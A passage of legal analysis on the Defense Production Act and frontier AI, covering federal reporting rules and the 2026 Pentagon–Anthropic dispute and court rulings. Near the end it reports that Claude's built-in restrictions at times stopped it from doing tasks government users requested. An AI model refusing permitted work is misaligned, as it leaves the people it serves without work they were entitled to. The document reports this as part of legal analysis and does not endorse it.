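Baker anticipated the power that Biden used and the kinds of company Biden used it on, but not computing thresholds, reports on the security of model weights, or the disclosure of safety tests. He was mainly concerned that the government might be surprised by a breakthrough or run short of what it needed, while the order also addressed what the models themselves might do.

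### From a survey to a rule that never took effect

BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developers on January 26, 2024. Three days later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, as saying the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. The government published almost nothing about the survey.

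In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would email BIS every quarter if they had passed a threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then send them questions, and they would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

| | Executive order (2023) | Proposed rule (2024) |
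|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, with connections above 100 gigabits per second, in a single data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, with connections above 300 gigabits per second, and no single-site condition |
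| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. The proposal also defined "company" to include universities and research centers, which would have settled another issue Baker raised, though only for the reporting requirement.

BIS took comments on the proposed rule until October 11, 2024, but never made it final. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the Code of Federal Regulations, but in July 2026 part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in the government's online edition.

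The only compulsory reporting under the order therefore came from the early survey. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, found that nobody had sued over it by July 2024, although Republican officials and industry groups had questioned its legality. The revocation removed Biden's instruction to collect the reports but left section 705 unchanged, so another president could issue a similar instruction.

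### Does safety reporting serve national defense?

Critics say that Biden used a law about production to regulate a technology he considered risky. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that presidents have used the Act for shortages and other tangible needs, and that AI was not in short supply. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but says that any demand for information must serve the Act's purpose of making critical goods and services available for national defense. On this view, vague concerns about ethics, bias and lost jobs do not justify such a demand.

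Much of Mehra's evidence comes from the order's opening statements of purpose and principles, which discuss discrimination, jobs and labeling AI content. A court would probably give more weight to section 4.2, which contains the reporting requirement. That section refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists concern weapons, hacking and loss of control.

The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which campaigns for lower taxes and limited government, went further. Its *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that nobody had yet proved AI vital to national defense. It noted that a $5 million prize for a model that could perform at the level of a Math Olympiad gold medalist was still unclaimed, and argued that designing weapons of mass destruction was far beyond that. This objection has largely lost its force. AI systems reached gold-medal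 level in 2025, and by June 2026 the Trump administration was worried enough about models that find and exploit software flaws to seek access to them before release.

Bullock and colleagues, at the Institute for Law & AI, defend the order's legal basis. They point out that Section 705 doesn't require an emergency and that the government had already listed several kinds of AI as potentially significant to national security. They also reject the distinction between production and safety, arguing that testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as machining its parts. As an example, they cite a 2018 BIS study of the C-17's suppliers, which included more than ten pages on physical security and cybersecurity.

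The proposed rule contained a stronger justification than the order. BIS explained that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software were already using AI. The government therefore needed to know how many companies could supply advanced models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used such models.

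That reasoning covers most of what the order required, including the security of model weights and tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. It fits less well with Buchanan's explanation that the government wanted to know whether products were safe for the public, and a company challenging the order would have quoted him.

Mehra does not rule out every reporting requirement. She thinks courts might well defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She would require a concrete link to defense, a specific threat and a tangible defense need. She takes the concrete link from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), an appeals court case about presidential power over government purchasing. That court struck down an order because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case is a weaker guide to the Defense Production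 Act than she suggests. Still, a future order would be safer in court if it met her conditions, and one limited to weapons, cyberattacks and the reliability of military systems probably could.

### Can a survey become a permanent reporting system?

Even Bullock and colleagues find this part of the order unusual. Past assessments described an industry at one point in time, whereas Biden's order called for reports indefinitely. In a 2025 notice about its general survey program, BIS lists the frequency of its surveys as "on occasion".

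The wording of section 705 favors the government. It covers "reports", record-keeping and information gathered by regulation, none of which suggests a one-time request. The sentence about industry studies begins with "includes", so the power is not limited to such studies. Quarterly reporting also makes practical sense for AI, because a survey of models in training could be out of date within months.

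The proposed rule was more vulnerable on scope. Officials are supposed to define an inquiry before they begin it, yet BIS would have sent its questions after a company came forward, on topics that "may not be limited to" those in the rule. A company could have argued that this was an open-ended investigation. BIS could have reduced that risk by publishing a fixed list of questions.

Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress before accepting that a statute gives the executive a power of vast importance. She concedes that courts have mainly applied it to agency regulations and that she has no figures for what the order would cost. BIS's estimate of the paperwork works out to about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, which is very little for businesses that can afford such training runs. The political importance of AI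 is a better argument for applying the doctrine than the cost of compliance.

The argument would be stronger if the government could have blocked a model's release. NTU called the order a "backdoor licensing regime", but section 4.2 required companies to report without making them wait for approval. Officials could have used the reports to pressure a company or to design a licensing system later, but they would have needed another legal power to stop a release.

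H.R. 7688 would limit the government to collecting "necessary" information. That would make a broad survey harder to defend, since the government would have to explain why it needed each category of answer. But the bill doesn't specify whether the government could ask about safety tests or require recurring reports.

### Would compulsory reports violate free speech?

Baker expected a First Amendment challenge, among others, but did not explain how the amendment would apply to a survey. Neither Mehra nor NTU relies on it. NTU complains instead that the order violated developers' privacy and property rights and put sensitive data at risk.

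Governments routinely require factual reports from businesses, including tax returns and accident records, despite the free speech argument that a written report is speech and the government may not force people to speak. The size of a training run, the location of a data center, and the results of tests, even embarrassing ones, are the same kind of fact.

Requirements to explain or evaluate are more open to challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Those reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects, and the state intended to publish them. Answers under section 705, by contrast, are confidential, and most of Biden's questions were technical. The question most open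 to challenge was probably the one asking how a company had met its "safety objectives", because developers disagree about what counts as safe. A court could strike out that question and leave the rest.

Keeping the reports confidential helps the government's case on free speech, but a breach could still expose valuable secrets. BIS recognized this risk and asked for advice on how to collect and store the data. It had not decided how to do so when the proposal died, so Baker's question about safeguards remains unanswered.

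### Voluntary access under Trump

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that sought earlier and more direct access to models than Biden had sought, but left that access voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a framework in which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, but the White House withdrew it in May after Trump raised concerns that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones.

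The order also replaces Biden's computing thresholds with classified tests of what models can do, and the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify. These tests should measure danger better, since a model trained with little computing power could still be good at hacking, but outsiders can't check where the threshold is.

Developers may decline to take part, and the order does not specify what happens to those who do. It expressly avoids creating a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit system. Arnold & Porter think that agencies could develop incentives to join and that voluntary standards could later become conditions of government contracts.

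Companies that take part voluntarily may also have less protection for their secrets than they had under Biden. Section 705 bans disclosure only of information the government obtains under that section, and the law firm Arnold & Porter says protection from public records requests is unsettled. A developer might reasonably prefer a compulsory survey with criminal penalties for leaks to a voluntary arrangement without such penalties.

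The government could still send a compulsory survey to a developer that refused. The order's promise to avoid licenses and permits would not prevent this, because a duty to report is not a license or a permit.

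## Can the Act force an AI company to supply its model on the government's terms?

The government can almost certainly use the Act to put its orders for an existing AI model ahead of other customers' orders. It is much less clear that the government can make a company drop its conditions on how customers use the model, and an order to retrain the model would be even harder to defend. No court has ruled on any of these demands. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

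### Must a company accept a new contract?

Section 101(a)(1) lets the president require that "performance under contracts or orders" for national defense take priority over other work. Baker reads "under" as implying that a contract already exists. But the same sentence lets the president require "acceptance and performance of such contracts or orders" by anyone he finds capable of performing them, which seems to cover new contracts too. Baker thinks the text supports either reading.

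For ordinary products, the broader reading is better. If the power covered only existing contracts, the word "acceptance" would be redundant, because a company that already has a contract has nothing left to accept. The Commerce Department's regulations also generally require suppliers to accept new rated orders.

The main doubt is whether the government can order a product the company does not already make. The president only has to find the company "capable" of the work, which helps the government, since a carmaker may well be capable of building ventilators. But the power to make companies accept orders exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and a company could argue that an order to create a new product has little to do with priority. By default, Commerce's regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, also lets a supplier reject a rated order "for an item not supplied or for a service not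 performed", but Commerce can direct otherwise, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

Baker reads the websites of FEMA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, as taking the broad view that companies must accept contracts even for things they don't ordinarily make. A court would probably give that view little weight. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, asks whether even Commerce's formal regulations interpret the Act correctly. Ward runs an industrial base division at the Pentagon, so he has no obvious interest in casting doubt on those regulations.

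The pandemic did not settle whether the Act can compel companies to make unfamiliar products. General Motors and Ford teamed up with companies that already made ventilators, and officials worked out other cases one at a time. Baker advises that if Congress wants to compel such production, it should say so clearly and address the resulting liability.

### The allocation authority

Under section 101(a)(2), the president can allocate resources "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense. Baker says presidents have used this power so little since the Korean War that nobody has tested what "manner", "conditions" and "extent" mean. He thinks such broad wording may make presidents reluctant to rely on it. He wants the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to advise on the power's scope and Congress to add guidance.

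Rozenshtein and Cecire both say the government also used the Act to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. Those cases involved physical goods in short supply, so they would give a judge little guidance on the terms of a software license.

Section 101(b) bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met. Trump and Biden both made these findings for COVID-19 supplies. This limit would matter if the government tried to reserve most of the country's AI chips. It would do little to protect a company ordered to serve one more customer, because such an order wouldn't affect general distribution in the civilian market.

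Baker also observes that merely having a power can give the government "sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. He was praising Biden's handling of vaccine production, where companies and officials mostly wanted the same thing. The same leverage also works on a company that objects. If the company can't tell how far the power extends and faces criminal penalties for guessing wrong, it may give in to a demand that a court would have rejected.

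### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.) Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

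In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

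Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or it might instead invoke the Act to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Neither invoked the Act, but Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in that period. The Act could most easily have supported this part of the plan, which only required Anthropic to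 continue work it had already agreed to do. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition, so compelling the company was unnecessary.

The Pentagon's case for unrestricted use is partly about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said these decisions belong to the commander in chief and the American people rather than to technology executives. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, had a more practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*,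 a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) also stresses the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

No commander would want to telephone a vendor in the middle of an operation. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to force Anthropic to sell, particularly since Hegseth told the company at the same meeting that he had many other vendors.

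### Faster access to the same model

Rozenshtein, whose February article draws on Baker's brief, argues that the legal answer depends on what the government demands. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in one of its lawsuits. Biden's reporting order makes it harder for a company to claim that AI falls outside the Act, but the order relied on a much milder power than Title I, so it does not show what the government can compel under that title.

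If the Pentagon only wanted Claude to process its requests before other customers' requests, the government would win easily. It could point to the plain words of section 101(a)(1) and to its regular use of priority ratings for software and IT services. Anthropic could object to defects in the order, such as a missing delivery date or the lack of an approved program that covers AI, but officials could fix those.

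But priority over other customers would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the terms. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, its regulation lets a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". An ordinary rated order would therefore have left both restrictions in place.

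### The same model without the restrictions

Hegseth most likely had this demand in mind. The government would argue that Claude without the usage policy is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, supplied on different terms. It could then issue a rated order and have Commerce override the supplier's right to insist on its usual terms, or use the allocation authority and treat removing the restrictions as one of the "conditions" the president may set.

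Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells. It would argue that because it offers nobody Claude without them, the government is demanding a new product, and that Congress has not clearly authorized such demands. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the 2024 study of the government's existing powers over frontier AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

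Six months later, Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual, which weakened the new-product argument because removing them would not have changed the model. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

Anthropic also has an argument that doesn't depend on calling Claude a new product. To "allocate" something normally means to share out a limited supply, and Commerce's own rules reserve the allocation authority for shortages that priority ratings can't handle without severe disruption. On that reading, the president's "conditions" cover who gets a scarce product and for what purpose, and they don't let him rewrite the license of a product he can already buy. The Pentagon was not short of Claude. The government would answer that section 101(a) doesn't mention shortages, which is true, and that "upon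 such conditions" has no stated limit. The allocation language probably helps the government less than Rozenshtein suggests, but a judge inclined to defer on military matters could accept the government's reading.

### A retrained model

Deleting contract terms might not be enough, because a model can refuse a task even if the contract allows it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) says that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One case was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. A government that wanted no refusals would have to order the company to train them out.

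The company has the stronger argument here because a retrained model looks like a new product, and the evidence in the California case supports that view. Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before deployment.

The government could cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. Retraining can count as a service under that definition, but this doesn't mean a company has to perform a service it doesn't offer. The government might do better to point to Claude Gov, the models Anthropic has provided for national security users since March 2025. If the company already adapts models for the military, another adapted model may count as an item it supplies. Anthropic would say that it has never supplied a model adapted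 for the uses it prohibits.

Baker expected the dispute between Apple and the FBI to be both a model for litigation over AI and a deterrent to it. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI asked courts to make Apple help unlock iPhones under the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to fill gaps in their procedures. A magistrate judge in New York refused, saying that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because Congress did confer a power to compel in that Act. He still finds the comparison instructive, since judges may balk at making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product. The comparison is closest for a demand to retrain the model, and has little bearing on a demand to change the contract, which would not require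 Anthropic to build anything.

Retraining also raises a free speech question. If a company's decisions about how to train its model are editorial choices, an order to remove Claude's objections to autonomous weapons would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The government could respond that a model's answers to soldiers on a classified network don't express Anthropic's views to anyone. That seems fair, and it makes the free speech claim less certain than it would be for a public chatbot.

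### Is this a major question?

A company would also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear wording from Congress. Ward thinks the Act is vulnerable because its phrase "necessary or appropriate" is the kind of broad wording the Supreme Court has recently found unclear. The Court has not defined "major", but Ward infers from its 2023 decision against Biden's cancellation of student debt that a program costing about $50 billion might qualify. He warns that a dollar threshold is a big oversimplification.

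Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, or one 250th of that amount, so an order to a single AI company would fall far short on cost alone. The company would have to rely on the order's political importance and on the size of the power claimed, since a president who can delete Anthropic's terms can delete any supplier's. The government would answer that Congress passed the Act precisely so that presidents could direct industry. Rozenshtein accepts that Congress clearly authorized some compulsion, but he thinks an order gets harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. He also notes that the Court used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, so citing an emergency would not be enough to avoid it.

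Judges have very little precedent to guide them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. The government did not rely on the Act in that case, but claimed that the Constitution gave the president the power directly. This leaves even less case law on the Act than Ward supposes, since Ward treats *Youngstown* as marking an outer limit of the Act.

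Ward worries more about delay than about the government losing in court, because a mobilization held up for years by litigation has failed even if the government wins. The first stage of a lawsuit by an AI company would probably be quick. Rozenshtein expects the company to comply under protest to avoid criminal penalties and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

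### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on March 9, and Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case went on. On August 27 she gave summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, mostly in Anthropic's favor. She held that the government had:

- retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment
- denied it due process by acting without notice or a chance to respond
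- broken the law on supply chain risks, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and not open disagreement over a contract
- acted arbitrarily in making the designation

Lin also held that nine departments and agencies had unlawfully cut Anthropic off. Lin ruled for the government on the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on the claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

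The Northern District of California did not decide what the Defense Production Act permits, because Hegseth never invoked it. Lin used his threat to do so as evidence, reasoning that invoking the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, which was inconsistent with a genuine belief that the company was an adversary that might sabotage its own software. She also found it inconsistent that Michael wrote to Amodei the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and that officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

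The inference is persuasive if the Pentagon feared sabotage, since it makes no sense to force a suspected saboteur to supply the military. It is less persuasive if officials feared that a supplier they depended on would refuse them at a critical moment, because that fear could be a reason either to compel the company or to stop using it.

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to a fear of that kind. The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under another law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, and challenges to that exclusion go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, and on September 25 it upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and a contract dispute had left officials unsure whether the model would perform as needed. This law covers manipulation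 by "any person", not only an adversary, which helps explain why the two courts reached different results. The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

Neither outcome is necessarily final. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably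 rehear the case.

If the September decision stands, the government will have less need to test the Act. It can threaten a reluctant AI company with exclusion, which an appeals court has upheld, instead of compulsion, which no court has examined. But exclusion does not get the Pentagon the model, so the Act would still matter if only one company had what the Pentagon needed. The D.C. Circuit may then decide the question, since H.R. 7688 would send every civil challenge under the Act there. When that court refused to suspend the exclusion, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company asking the court for an emergency order against the Act could expect the same reasoning.
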